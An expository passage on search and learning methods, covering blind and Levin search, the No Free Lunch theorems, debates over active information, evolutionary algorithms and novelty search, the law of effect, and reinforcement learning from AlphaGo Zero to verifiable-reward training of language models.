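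The problem is the constant factor in the running time. Giving each program in the list half the time of the one before it is wasteful. A better schedule gives every program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the total time, which reduces the factor to about 2^ℓ. But a program of 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters long, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. Even if that program could solve a problem in one step, the search might need 10³⁰¹ steps to reach it. Mathematicians who call the algorithm optimal are comparing how running times grow with input size, which ignores constant factors, however large.

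So Levin's search is still blind, but it searches over programs instead of answers. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has built on Levin's method, describes the starting bias of such a search as a probability distribution over programs. If a program has probability P and runs for T steps, finding and running it takes about T/P steps, which is the 1/p formula multiplied by the running time. The method works well when a short program produces a much longer answer, and better still if the designer knows enough to give promising programs higher probabilities.

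### No Free Lunch

Levin's search requires an enormous amount of computation because it treats all problems alike. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no general method can beat blind search on most problems without knowing something about them, even if it learns from its failures as it goes. Here "most problems" means most of the problems that are mathematically possible.

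In their setting, a problem is a function that gives every candidate a score, so the theorem covers graded checkers as well as all-or-nothing ones. An algorithm is a rule for choosing the next candidate based on the scores so far, without scoring any candidate twice. According to the theorem, if we average over every possible function, all algorithms have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. They therefore have the same average success on any measure that depends only on those scores. In a search for the highest score, for example, an algorithm that moves towards better candidates does no better on average than one that moves towards worse ones.

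If three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, there are only eight possible functions, few enough to check in full. Two searches are allowed two trials each. The fixed search tries A and then B. The adaptive search tries C first, then A if C scored 1 or B if C scored 0.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed search sees | Adaptive search sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
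| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each search produces each of the four possible pairs of scores exactly twice and finds eight 1s in total. This is because, whatever the scores so far, half of the functions that fit them give any particular untried candidate a 0 and half give it a 1. Past scores therefore don't help predict the next one, and using them to choose candidates gives no advantage.

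Now suppose the designer knows that A and C always have the same score. Four functions remain, the ones that begin and end with the same digit. The adaptive search finds five 1s on these functions and the fixed search finds four, because a success at C now predicts a success at A. The adaptive search finds three 1s on the other four functions and the fixed search finds four. The gain on the first group equals the loss on the second, as the theorem requires, but a designer who never faces functions from the second group keeps the gain. Wolpert and Macready describe this in terms of how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it will face.

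The theorem's average treats every way of assigning scores to candidates as equally likely, an assumption that fails for structured problems. Almost all of these assignments have no pattern. With a million candidates, there are 2 to the power of a million all-or-nothing checkers, and programs of up to 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them. Any checker that a person could write on a page belongs to a tiny minority, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that all algorithms do equally well on that minority, or that any particular algorithm does well. According to Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, a summary of a later paper by Wolpert, the importance of the theorems lies in analysing cases where problems are not equally likely.

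### Whether a successful search had its information beforehand

William Dembski and Robert Marks drew a stronger conclusion from results like this one. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer, and Marks is an electrical engineer. They argue that search algorithms cannot create information, so when one succeeds at a hard problem, somebody must have put information about the problem into it first.

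Dembski and Marks measure that information by comparing a search's chance of success, q, with a blind search's chance, p. They call log₂(q/p) the search's active information. In one of their examples, a thief has time for eight tries at a lock with five wheels of ten digits each. With no information, the thief's chance is 8 in 100,000. If the thief knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the chance is 8 in 3,125, which is 32 times better, or 5 bits of active information. The information has to be accurate, because a thief who wrongly believes that every digit is odd will never open the lock.

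Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, ask where the assistance for a successful search comes from. A theorem they published with Winston Ewert is meant to show that a machine can't avoid the difficulty of blind search by searching blindly for a better search. The theorem represents each search by the probabilities of its possible final results. Averaged over all such searches, the chance of success is p, the same as for a blind one. At most a fraction p/q of them can therefore have a chance of q or more, since otherwise the average would be higher than p. No more than one search in 32 is as good as the informed thief's, so picking such a search blindly takes at least the 5 bits of information that it saves. Dembski was still defending the general argument in January 2026, when he applied it to the origins of life in Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation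 to Biological Origins*.

The arithmetic is sound, but its implications are disputed, particularly whether choosing at random from all these searches resembles anything that happens in the world. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, object that most of the searches in the collection select candidates regardless of quality, or even select bad ones. A process that favours fitter organisms is a rare exception among these searches, but differences in fitness between organisms are enough to produce it without a designer choosing it.

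They illustrate this with an imaginary creature that has 1,000 letters of DNA. In each generation it compares all 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one letter, and moves to the best one if it is fitter than its own. After one move, its chance of having reached the best possible sequence is about 3,001 times that of a single random draw. Even when English gave the sequences random fitnesses with no pattern, the creature typically stopped at a sequence better than 99.98% of the rest.

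These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the creature examines 3,001 sequences before its first move. A blind search that drew 3,001 sequences at random would have practically the same chance of finding the best one, and the best of several thousand random draws also beats about 99.98% of the rest. When fitnesses have no pattern, the No Free Lunch theorem guarantees this result if every check is counted. The example does show that comparing a search with a single random draw is a poor test of whether the search contains information. By their own account, Dembski and Marks credit 1,024 blind tries with 10 bits of active information, although the search was given no information.

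Felsenstein and English make a stronger argument about smooth fitness surfaces, on which similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. If every move brought the creature one letter closer to the best sequence, it would get there from any starting point within 1,000 moves, after about three million checks. A blind search would need around 10⁶⁰² draws. They argue that ordinary physics makes real surfaces fairly smooth, because most parts of an organism interact only weakly with distant parts. Changing one letter is therefore usually much less disruptive than changing all of them, and two harmful changes together usually do more harm than one. They leave the question of who or what arranged the laws of physics to cosmologists.

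Dembski and Marks show that a search cannot reliably beat blind search unless it fits its problem, and they give a way to measure the improvement, but they do not show that a designer supplied the fit. Regularities in the world can also supply it, much as the glass fibre supplied information to Ashby's homeostat. Critics of Dembski and Marks show that such regularities exist and can improve a search enormously, though a general argument of this kind can't establish that the regularities are strong enough to account for any particular organ or protein.

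When people build a machine, somebody has often supplied information beforehand, though not necessarily the answer. Someone can tell the thief that all the digits are even without knowing the combination, and that provides 5 of the 16.6 bits needed to pick one combination from 100,000.

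## Evolutionary search: building on partial success

If each wheel of the thief's lock clicked when it reached the right digit, the thief could set the wheels one at a time, in at most 50 tries instead of 100,000. The clicks make the lock a graded checker. The thief still knows nothing about the combination beforehand, but can build each try on the ones before it.

In his 1956 paper, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby calculated how much time this can save on a problem with 1,000 components, each of which can take 100 values. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing them at one a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. A device that tested a million every microsecond would still need about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if the searcher can settle each component separately, there are only 100 × 1,000, or 100,000, values to test, which takes a little over a day at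 one a second.

The saving depends on whether parts of the problem can be solved separately. If the homeostat could have set each of its four 25-position switches independently, it would have needed at most 100 trials instead of 390,625. It could not, because a good position for one switch depended on the positions of the other three.

Ashby expected most real problems to lie between these extremes. Sometimes one part of a system affects another but not the reverse, so a searcher can settle the first part and then the second. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had calculated that a relay network able to compute any possible function of its inputs would have to be so large that relays seemed useless for switching. Relays worked in practice because the functions engineers needed usually split into smaller groups of variables. This encouraged Ashby, who hoped that social and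 economic problems would split in the same way, but he admitted that nobody had properly investigated this.

Continuity also helps, for the same reason smooth fitness surfaces do. Ashby's example was aircraft design. Engineers can test a few designs and move towards the better ones, except where performance changes abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound. Ashby thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain because moving a rook by one square can transform the value of a position.

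### Cumulative selection

Minsky called the general idea the progress principle. In *Problem Solving*, a chapter of *The Society of Mind*, he wrote that a way to detect progress can greatly reduce an exhaustive search. He compared this kind of search to climbing an unfamiliar hill in the dark by feeling for the steepest way up at every step. He warned that the climber may get stuck on a minor peak, and that for a hard problem, recognising progress may be almost as difficult as finding the solution.

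*Cumulative selection* starts each round of a search from the best candidates of earlier rounds. The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known demonstration in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, using the same 28-character line from *Hamlet* as the typing example. His program began with a random string and made copies of it with occasional random errors. It kept the copy that most resembled the line, copied that one the same way, and reached the full line within a few dozen generations.

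The average number of trials is easy to calculate for a simpler version in which each trial replaces one randomly chosen character with a random one, and the program keeps the change unless it makes the match worse. When i characters are wrong, the chance of correcting one is i/28 × 1/27, or i/756, so the average wait is 756/i trials. A random string starts with about 27 wrong characters, and adding up the waits from i = 27 down to 1 gives about 2,900 trials. At a billion trials a second, this takes three microseconds, compared with 4 × 10²³ years for blind search.

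This demonstrates cumulative selection but not discovery. The program scores a string by comparing it with the target, so Dawkins had to type in the answer before the search began. He said this made the program a misleading model of evolution, which has no distant target. But a score can measure progress without containing the answer, as the size of the outer hexagon does in the packing problem.

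### The (1+1) algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches by cumulative selection, using random changes to make new candidates from old ones. The simplest keeps one candidate and makes one altered copy at a time, so researchers call it the (1+1) algorithm. Its candidates are strings of n bits. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019) gives the procedure:

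1. Choose a string at random.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit of the copy with probability 1/n.
3. Score the copy. If it scores at least as well as the current string, it becomes the current string. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Return to step 2, unless the current string is a solution.

On average, one bit flips per copy. When n is large, about 37% of copies are identical to the original, another 37% differ in one bit, and the rest differ in two or more. Any number of bits can flip at once, so the algorithm always has some chance of reaching the solution in a single step. The time it takes depends on what researchers call the landscape, which is how the scores are arranged across the candidates. Mathematicians have worked out the average time for several landscapes, including three that show how much the arrangement matters.

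In the easiest of the three, every correct bit adds one point. If i bits are wrong, a copy is better whenever one of those bits flips and no other bit does. The chance of this is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most en/i trials. The waits add up to about en ln n. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) derives an upper limit of en(1 + ln(n/2)), or about 1,340 trials for 100 bits. A designer who knew how the scoring worked could do it in 101, by scoring one string and then flipping each bit in turn to see if the score rose. The algorithm needs more trials because it chooses which bits to flip at random.

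In the next landscape, the solution scores one point and every other string scores nothing. Since the algorithm accepts ties, it accepts every copy and wanders at random. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) notes that this is equivalent to evolution without selection. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, gives the average time as about 1.58 × 2ⁿ trials, a result that Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer proved in 1999. Guessing a fresh random string each time would take 2ⁿ trials on average. The algorithm is slower because 37% of its copies repeat the string it has just tested.

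In the third landscape, the solution has the highest score, but every other string earns a point for each wrong bit. The algorithm therefore climbs to the string that differs from the solution in every bit. It can leave that string only if all n bits flip in the same copy, which has a chance of 1 in nⁿ. Doerr points out that the average time is at most nⁿ on any landscape, because every copy has at least that chance of being the solution.

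| Landscape | Average number of trials | 20 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct bit counts | at most en(1 + ln(n/2)) | 180 | 1,340 |
| One isolated solution | about 1.58 × 2ⁿ | 1.7 million | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Scores point away from the solution | about nⁿ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰⁰ |

All three checkers identify the solution without error, but such a checker can still be weak if it gives no guidance along the way or gives misleading guidance. Misleading guidance is much worse than none. Random guessing finds a 20-bit solution in about a million trials whatever the scores are, so on the third landscape a designer would do far better to ignore the scores. Researchers call such a landscape *deceptive*.

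Many landscapes are deceptive only in places. Suppose the score rises with each correct bit until only k bits are wrong, then drops until all k are right. Doerr reports that the average time then grows as nᵏ. For n = 100 bits, crossing a gap of two bits takes on the order of 10,000 trials, and crossing a gap of five takes 10 billion. Severe deception also occurs in ordinary problems, such as dividing a list of jobs between machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. In the worst cases, the (1+1) algorithm's average time on this problem grows roughly as fast as on the third landscape.

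Designers can help a search leave a minor peak by varying the mutation rate, so that some copies differ from the original in many bits. This cuts the time on the third landscape to about 2ⁿ multiplied by a power of n, which is far less than before but still no better than guessing. Another method, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often when the drop is large or the search has run for a long time. These methods help a search leave a bad region but don't guide it to a better one, and the No Free Lunch theorem shows that no method works best on every landscape.

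The computer scientist Leslie Valiant extended this kind of analysis to evolution in general in his 2009 paper *Evolvability*. He asked which functions a population could evolve in a realistic number of generations if the only feedback was how well each organism did on average across many situations. He proved that some simple functions can evolve this way, such as one that checks whether all the inputs in a particular set are on. Others cannot, such as one that checks whether an odd number of the inputs in the set are on, even though it is short enough to write on one line. When all combinations of inputs are equally common, a candidate that has the set wrong by even one input gives the right answer exactly half the time. All the wrong candidates therefore do equally well, and the right one is as isolated as the solution in the second landscape.

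### Friedberg's program-writing machine

One of the first attempts to evolve computer programs did worse than random guessing. Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, ran the experiment in the summer of 1957 on an IBM 704 at the company's research centre in Poughkeepsie. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he used the machine to simulate a computer he had designed, called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner".

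Each candidate was a program of 64 instructions. The teacher set a simple task, such as reading two stored bits and recording whether both were 1. It then ran the program and reported only whether it had succeeded. After a success, the learner made that program's instructions more likely to appear in the same places in later programs.

The machine learned some of these tasks, but on one of the simplest it failed several hundred thousand times before its first success. It took around 1,000 times as long as picking whole programs at random would have. Harder tasks were impractical. If a task had two parts as hard as this one, and the teacher passed only programs that did both, the search would take several hundred thousand times longer. If the teacher passed each part separately, it would take only about twice as long.

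The all-or-nothing teacher gave the machine little to learn from, but that does not explain why the machine did worse than chance. One reason is that it changed only one instruction at a time. After a failure, its next program was nearly the same as the one that had just failed, whereas a random program would have been a fresh attempt. Another reason is that it gave credit to instructions individually. An instruction that moves a bit from one place to another may be essential in one program and ruin another, so its past successes are a poor guide to its value.

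Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that the machine had succeeded, but that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was as far from his final goal as the person who discovered that paper sticks to a comb was from discovering radio.

Friedberg and two colleagues then tried to improve the machine. They changed how it generated programs and assigned credit, and started some runs with a few useful instructions already in place. Its performance improved to only slightly worse than chance. They also compared it with versions that did not score instructions, and concluded that the scoring could help (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959, *A Learning Machine*).

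Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had only made the search more random, and so closer to blind search, and he wanted to see results better than chance before calling it learning. His objection is persuasive, because a method can improve on a poor version of itself and still be useless. Friedberg and colleagues had more success when they divided a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order of difficulty. That experiment didn't score instructions, so its success is evidence for searching part by part, not for the learning method.

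### Logic functions in digital organisms

A much later experiment compared the two kinds of checker directly. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a software system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but do nothing else. Of each program's 50 instructions, 35 had no effect. Random copying errors then changed, added or removed instructions.

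A program ran faster, and so could copy itself more often, if it performed certain logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five nand operations, combined with other instructions that move the strings around. The shortest program the researchers could write for it by hand had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32. Eight simpler functions each multiplied it by 2 to 16, depending on how many nand operations they needed.

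When all nine functions earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, even though the reward for EQU was the same and each population tested more programs on average (about 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). The extra trials made no difference because there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions. EQU could still evolve occasionally without the other rewards, since 50 failures are consistent with a chance of up to about 6% per population, but that is far below the 46% that succeeded with them.

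The populations did not need any particular simpler function to evolve EQU. Lenski and colleagues also removed the reward for one or two of the eight, in every possible combination, and ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of 360 populations (34%) overall. The drop from 46% is small enough that it could be due to chance. So the checker has to reward some useful steps, but the designer does not have to know which ones.

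The researchers saved the whole ancestry of each population, so they could trace how EQU evolved. In the population they studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Yet only one mutation separated the program from its parent. The parent already had nearly all the other necessary instructions, and 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions. So a single random change could produce a function that no search would be likely to assemble all at once.

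Not every step was an improvement. A mutation in that program's parent had removed its ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its reproduction rate by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the offspring, it could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier. The (1+1) algorithm would have discarded such a program immediately, but in a population of 3,600 a poor candidate can survive long enough to reproduce.

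Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function that can be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved when those functions earned no reward. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that evolution can produce complex features, but it is less help to a designer with an unsolved problem. The researchers could already write a program for EQU, and they set the rewards by counting nand operations, so they had a good idea of what progress would look like. A designer who does not understand a problem may reward the wrong steps.

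### Rewarding novelty

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied what happens when the steps that a checker rewards lead to a dead end. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to get through a maze. Each controller was a small neural network that turned readings from the robot's sensors into movements. The sensors measured the distance to the nearest walls and the direction of the goal.

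They used the same evolutionary algorithm with three ways of scoring the robots:

- Goal distance: a robot scored better the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line.
- Novelty: a robot scored better the further it finished from the places where other robots had ended up. The program compared it with the current population and with an archive of robots that had been unusual in their time.
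- Random: each robot received a random score.

In the easier of two mazes, novelty and goal distance both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty took an average of 18,274 trials and goal distance 56,334. Random scores succeeded in 21 runs. The harder maze had a dead end close to the goal, and a robot had to go through areas much further away to reach the goal. With up to 250,000 trials per run, goal distance succeeded in only three of 40 runs and random scores in four. Novelty succeeded in 39, after an average of 35,109 trials.

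Goal distance failed because it didn't measure how much a robot's controller still had to change to reach the goal. A robot in the dead end was close to the goal, but its controller needed large changes, and the first of them lowered its score. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart seems the direct way out but you first have to push them together. Novelty search got past the dead end because, once several robots had finished there, it gave very low scores to others that did the same.

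Novelty search had a smaller advantage in a second experiment, in which a two-legged robot had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could. Controllers evolved for novelty travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those evolved for distance travelled 2.88 metres. Early in such a search, a distance score tends to favour robots that fall a long way forwards. A robot that begins to swing its legs back and forth, as walking requires, gets no credit if it falls over sooner. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score based on it will help to reach it.

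The goal-distance score was a poor one for this maze. A score based on the length of the remaining route, instead of the straight-line distance, would not have drawn the robots into the dead end, so the experiment is not evidence against every score based on a goal. But measuring the remaining route requires knowing a way through the maze, and a designer searching for an unknown solution usually has no comparable knowledge.

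Novelty search still depends on a checker that can detect success. The program doesn't use the goal to guide its search, but it does check whether each robot has reached the end of the maze, so that it can stop when one has.

Novelty search also depends on the designer's choice of which differences count as new. Finishing position suits a maze well, because the task is to finish in a particular place. When Lehman and Stanley counted robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. It did about as well as with finishing position when they recorded a robot's position 200 times during its run, although robots could then differ in vastly more ways. When they divided the maze into only 16 squares and treated robots that finished in the same square as identical, the search still worked but took about three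 times as long.

The most serious objection to novelty search is that there may be too many ways for a behavior to be new. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the harder maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander into the empty space outside. A robot could then earn a high score by going somewhere slightly different out there, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the two successes when robots were scored on their distance from the goal. Much of novelty search's earlier success had depended on the walls limiting where a robot could go.

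They therefore recommend novelty search mainly for problems where the environment restricts what a candidate can do. They doubt that it would suit tasks without such limits, such as classifying patterns. Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest combining it with a conventional score. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with goal distance found more exact ones.

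## Trial-and-error learning: search that changes its own generator

An evolutionary algorithm keeps its successful candidates, then copies and alters them. A trial-and-error learner can discard every candidate and still improve if each result changes what it is likely to try next. Friedberg's program-writing machine learned this way and did worse than chance, but animals do much better.

### The law of effect

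In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, for example. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it released the latch by accident. Over repeated trials it dropped the useless movements and escaped sooner. The improvement was usually gradual, so Thorndike doubted that the cats had understood the latch.

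Thorndike's law of effect states that an action with a satisfying result becomes more likely in the same situation, and one with an unpleasant result becomes less likely. The cat's stock of movements is the generator, and its response to food or discomfort is the checker.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces the idea back before Thorndike, to an 1859 book by Alexander Bain. Bain wrote that an animal keeps up an action begun "by spontaneous accident" if the action eases a pain or prolongs a pleasure. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner later stressed the likeness to natural selection, since successful actions recur much as successful organisms leave offspring.

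### Campbell's blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell extended the principle to all kinds of knowledge in a 1960 paper, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, quotes his claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

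Campbell preferred "blind" to "random" because the trials don't have to be equally likely or independent of one another. ISSS's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, a page from the International Society for the Systems Sciences, gives the core of the idea: the source of variation is unrelated to the conditions that favour keeping a variant. Campbell himself set three conditions:

1. The trials do not depend on the state of the environment when they occur.
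2. A correct trial is no more likely to come at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than any particular incorrect trial.
3. A trial does not correct an earlier one by using the direction of its error.

A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern is blind in this sense, because its path does not depend on where the aircraft are. A child playing hot and cold uses the error in each step to choose the next, so the child's search is not blind.

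Campbell had two answers to the objection that people rarely solve problems blindly, as when a plumber with a leaking pipe checks the joints first. He argued that the knowledge guiding the plumber came from earlier blind trials, and that a guided search also contains blind variation at some other level, such as in the ideas the plumber considers and rejects without trying them. *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell in holding that all knowledge can be traced back to earlier blind trials.

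These answers rescue the thesis by changing it from the claim that every trial is blind, which is easy to test and false, to the claim that every guided trial rests on earlier blind ones. The new claim is much harder to test, because a defender can always suppose that the earlier trials took place. *Without Miracles* concedes that some ways of stating the theory make it true by definition. The word "inductive" also narrows Campbell's thesis. Someone who derives the difference-of-squares trick from algebra works out a consequence of what they already know, so on a strict reading the thesis doesn't cover that derivation.

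By 2013 the argument had gone on for half a century. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that it may have lasted so long because neither side had properly defined blindness or creativity. He describes each idea by how likely it was to come up, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. Blindness is then a matter of degree. An entrant in Pomerance's contest who knew the trick would have been far less blind than a machine that counts upward.

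### Dennett's argument

Campbell presented his thesis as a theory of how knowledge grows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar conclusion from the task of psychology itself. In *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975), he argued that we can know, before doing any research, that an adequate psychological theory must use some version of the law of effect.

Economists can take it for granted that people have wants and beliefs and act sensibly on them, but psychologists have to explain how such creatures are possible. Explaining intelligence by an intelligent creator, or by a clever little man in the brain who reads the incoming signals, leaves the creator or the little man unexplained. Natural selection avoids this problem because mutation and death require no understanding. The law of effect also avoids it, because an animal's evolved responses to food and injury mechanically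 strengthen some of its more or less arbitrary habits and weaken others.

The behaviourists' version of the law is too weak, however, because it can only select actions that an animal has already performed. Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, gives the example of someone who hands over their wallet the first time they are held up at gunpoint. Nobody has ever rewarded them for doing this, so a behaviourist has to suppose, without any record of it, that they were once rewarded for something relevantly similar.

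Dennett's solution was to move selection inside the animal. Suppose some animals have an "inner environment", a part of the brain that gives feedback on an action before they perform it. In some of them it will favour bad actions, but in a few it will, by chance, favour good ones, and those animals will survive and reproduce. They learn faster and more safely than an animal that has to try everything. Dennett quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that this lets our hypotheses "die in our stead".

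The argument works by elimination. Dennett admitted that selection might not be the only way to explain purpose without presupposing it, but said it was the only one anyone had found. That is a good reason to favour selection, but it does not show that every adequate theory must include it.

Godfrey-Smith also describes a kind of learning that involves no trials. Pavlov's dogs came to expect food when they heard a bell, although nothing they did had brought the food. Three nerve cells are enough for a simple version. The first responds to food and makes the second fire, which triggers salivation. The third responds to the bell and has only a weak connection to the second. If the connection between two cells strengthens whenever they fire together, the bell will eventually trigger salivation by itself. An animal could learn this way even if it could not tell a good outcome from a bad one.

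Such learning is widespread. The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, can do it, as can spiders and wasps. But the survey Godfrey-Smith relies on reports no learning from reward in any of the three, though experimenters may not have used the right tests. He notes that some specialists doubt whether experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning.

Dennett could reply that evolution supplied both the wiring and the salivation. This preserves the claim that generate-and-test is needed at some level, but turns it into a claim about ancestry. A psychologist could no longer use it to determine whether a particular animal learned a particular thing by trying alternatives.

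The inner environment raises a similar difficulty. In later work Dennett counted an animal as testing its ideas internally if it used any information to filter what it tried. Godfrey-Smith objects that Pavlov's dogs would then qualify. An inner process is generate-and-test only if it produces an option and assesses its likely consequences. As an example of a more demanding ability, he describes an animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch and realises that it could shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested for this with a puzzle box. Two-year-old children found the equivalent of shaking the branch, but New Caledonian crows only repeated actions that had already earned them food. Dennett's argument depends on whether the children ran through several options in their heads or saw the answer directly, and the experiment doesn't show which they did.

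### The update step by step

Reinforcement learning is the machine version of the law of effect. Its generator, which researchers call a policy, gives each possible action a probability, and its checker returns a score, or reward. A basic method repeats four steps:

1. Sample several attempts from the generator.
2. Score each attempt.
3. Subtract the average score from each score.
4. Adjust the generator so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores become less likely.

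Ronald Williams set out the general mathematics in 1992. Each update changes the generator's adjustable numbers, or parameters, θ, by α times the average of (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇log π(yᵢ), where rᵢ is the score of attempt yᵢ, r̄ is the average score, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move θ to make that attempt more likely. The method is called a policy gradient because it uses this gradient to adjust the generator, or policy.

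Suppose a program can use method A, which works 75% of the time, or method B, which works 25%, on a type of problem. The program has no record of these figures. It has one parameter, θ, and chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It starts at θ = 0, so the two methods are equally likely. In its first eight attempts it uses each method four times. A passes three times and B passes once, so the average score is 0.5.

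| Result | Attempts | Score minus average | Slope for θ | Total push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| A fails | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| B passes | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| B fails | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.75 |

The pushes add up to 1, an average of 0.125 per attempt. With α = 2, θ rises to 0.25 and the chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 56%. If every later round also matched the averages, the program would choose A 90% of the time after 13 rounds, and its success rate would rise from 50% to 70%. The success rate could never exceed 75%, because the program has no better method than A.

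The update made B more likely after its one success and A less likely after its one failure. It can't separate luck from merit in a single attempt, but over many attempts the luck tends to cancel out. The basic update also can't identify which steps within an attempt helped, so when a long solution passes, it makes every step more likely, including any that were useless or wrong.

An evolutionary algorithm gets variety from mutation and has no memory apart from its population, while a reinforcement learner gets variety from sampling and stores what it has learned in its parameters. The same parameters produce its attempts at every problem, so practice on one problem can improve or damage its performance on another. In the two-method example, learning amounts to evolution without mutation, because A becomes more common but a method C can never appear. A large neural network is less restricted,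 since changing millions of parameters can produce combinations it would practically never have produced before.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, shows how far a learner can get with a checker that reports only wins and losses. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from records of human games, and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained AlphaGo Zero without such records. They gave it the rules and had it play against itself, starting with random moves.

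A neural network took in the board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 possible continuations, using the network to decide which to follow. This usually led to a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then shifted the network's move probabilities towards the choices made after looking ahead, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games. The improved network made the next round of looking ahead more accurate, and the process repeated.

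After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues trained a similar network to imitate expert players, and it predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of play and later came to prefer some that experts did not use.

A beginner who plays only professionals will lose every game, and the results won't show which moves were better than others. AlphaGo Zero avoided this by playing against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong. Even when both sides moved at random, one of them won, which gave the program something to learn from. The rules of Go also gave its designers an error-free checker and a perfect simulator for looking ahead, which few practical problems provide.

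### Learning from rare successes

Language models learn from checked answers in much the same way, through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the successful solutions. For coding problems, the checker runs tests on the code.

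Training for these models starts from a base model rather than from random play. The base model has already learned from text that includes many worked solutions, so researchers disagree about whether the further training creates new abilities or makes the model use existing ones more often. They usually measure this by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

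Training often uses groups of eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, they all score zero, so none is above or below average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with a success | Sets of 256 with a success |
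|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 23% |
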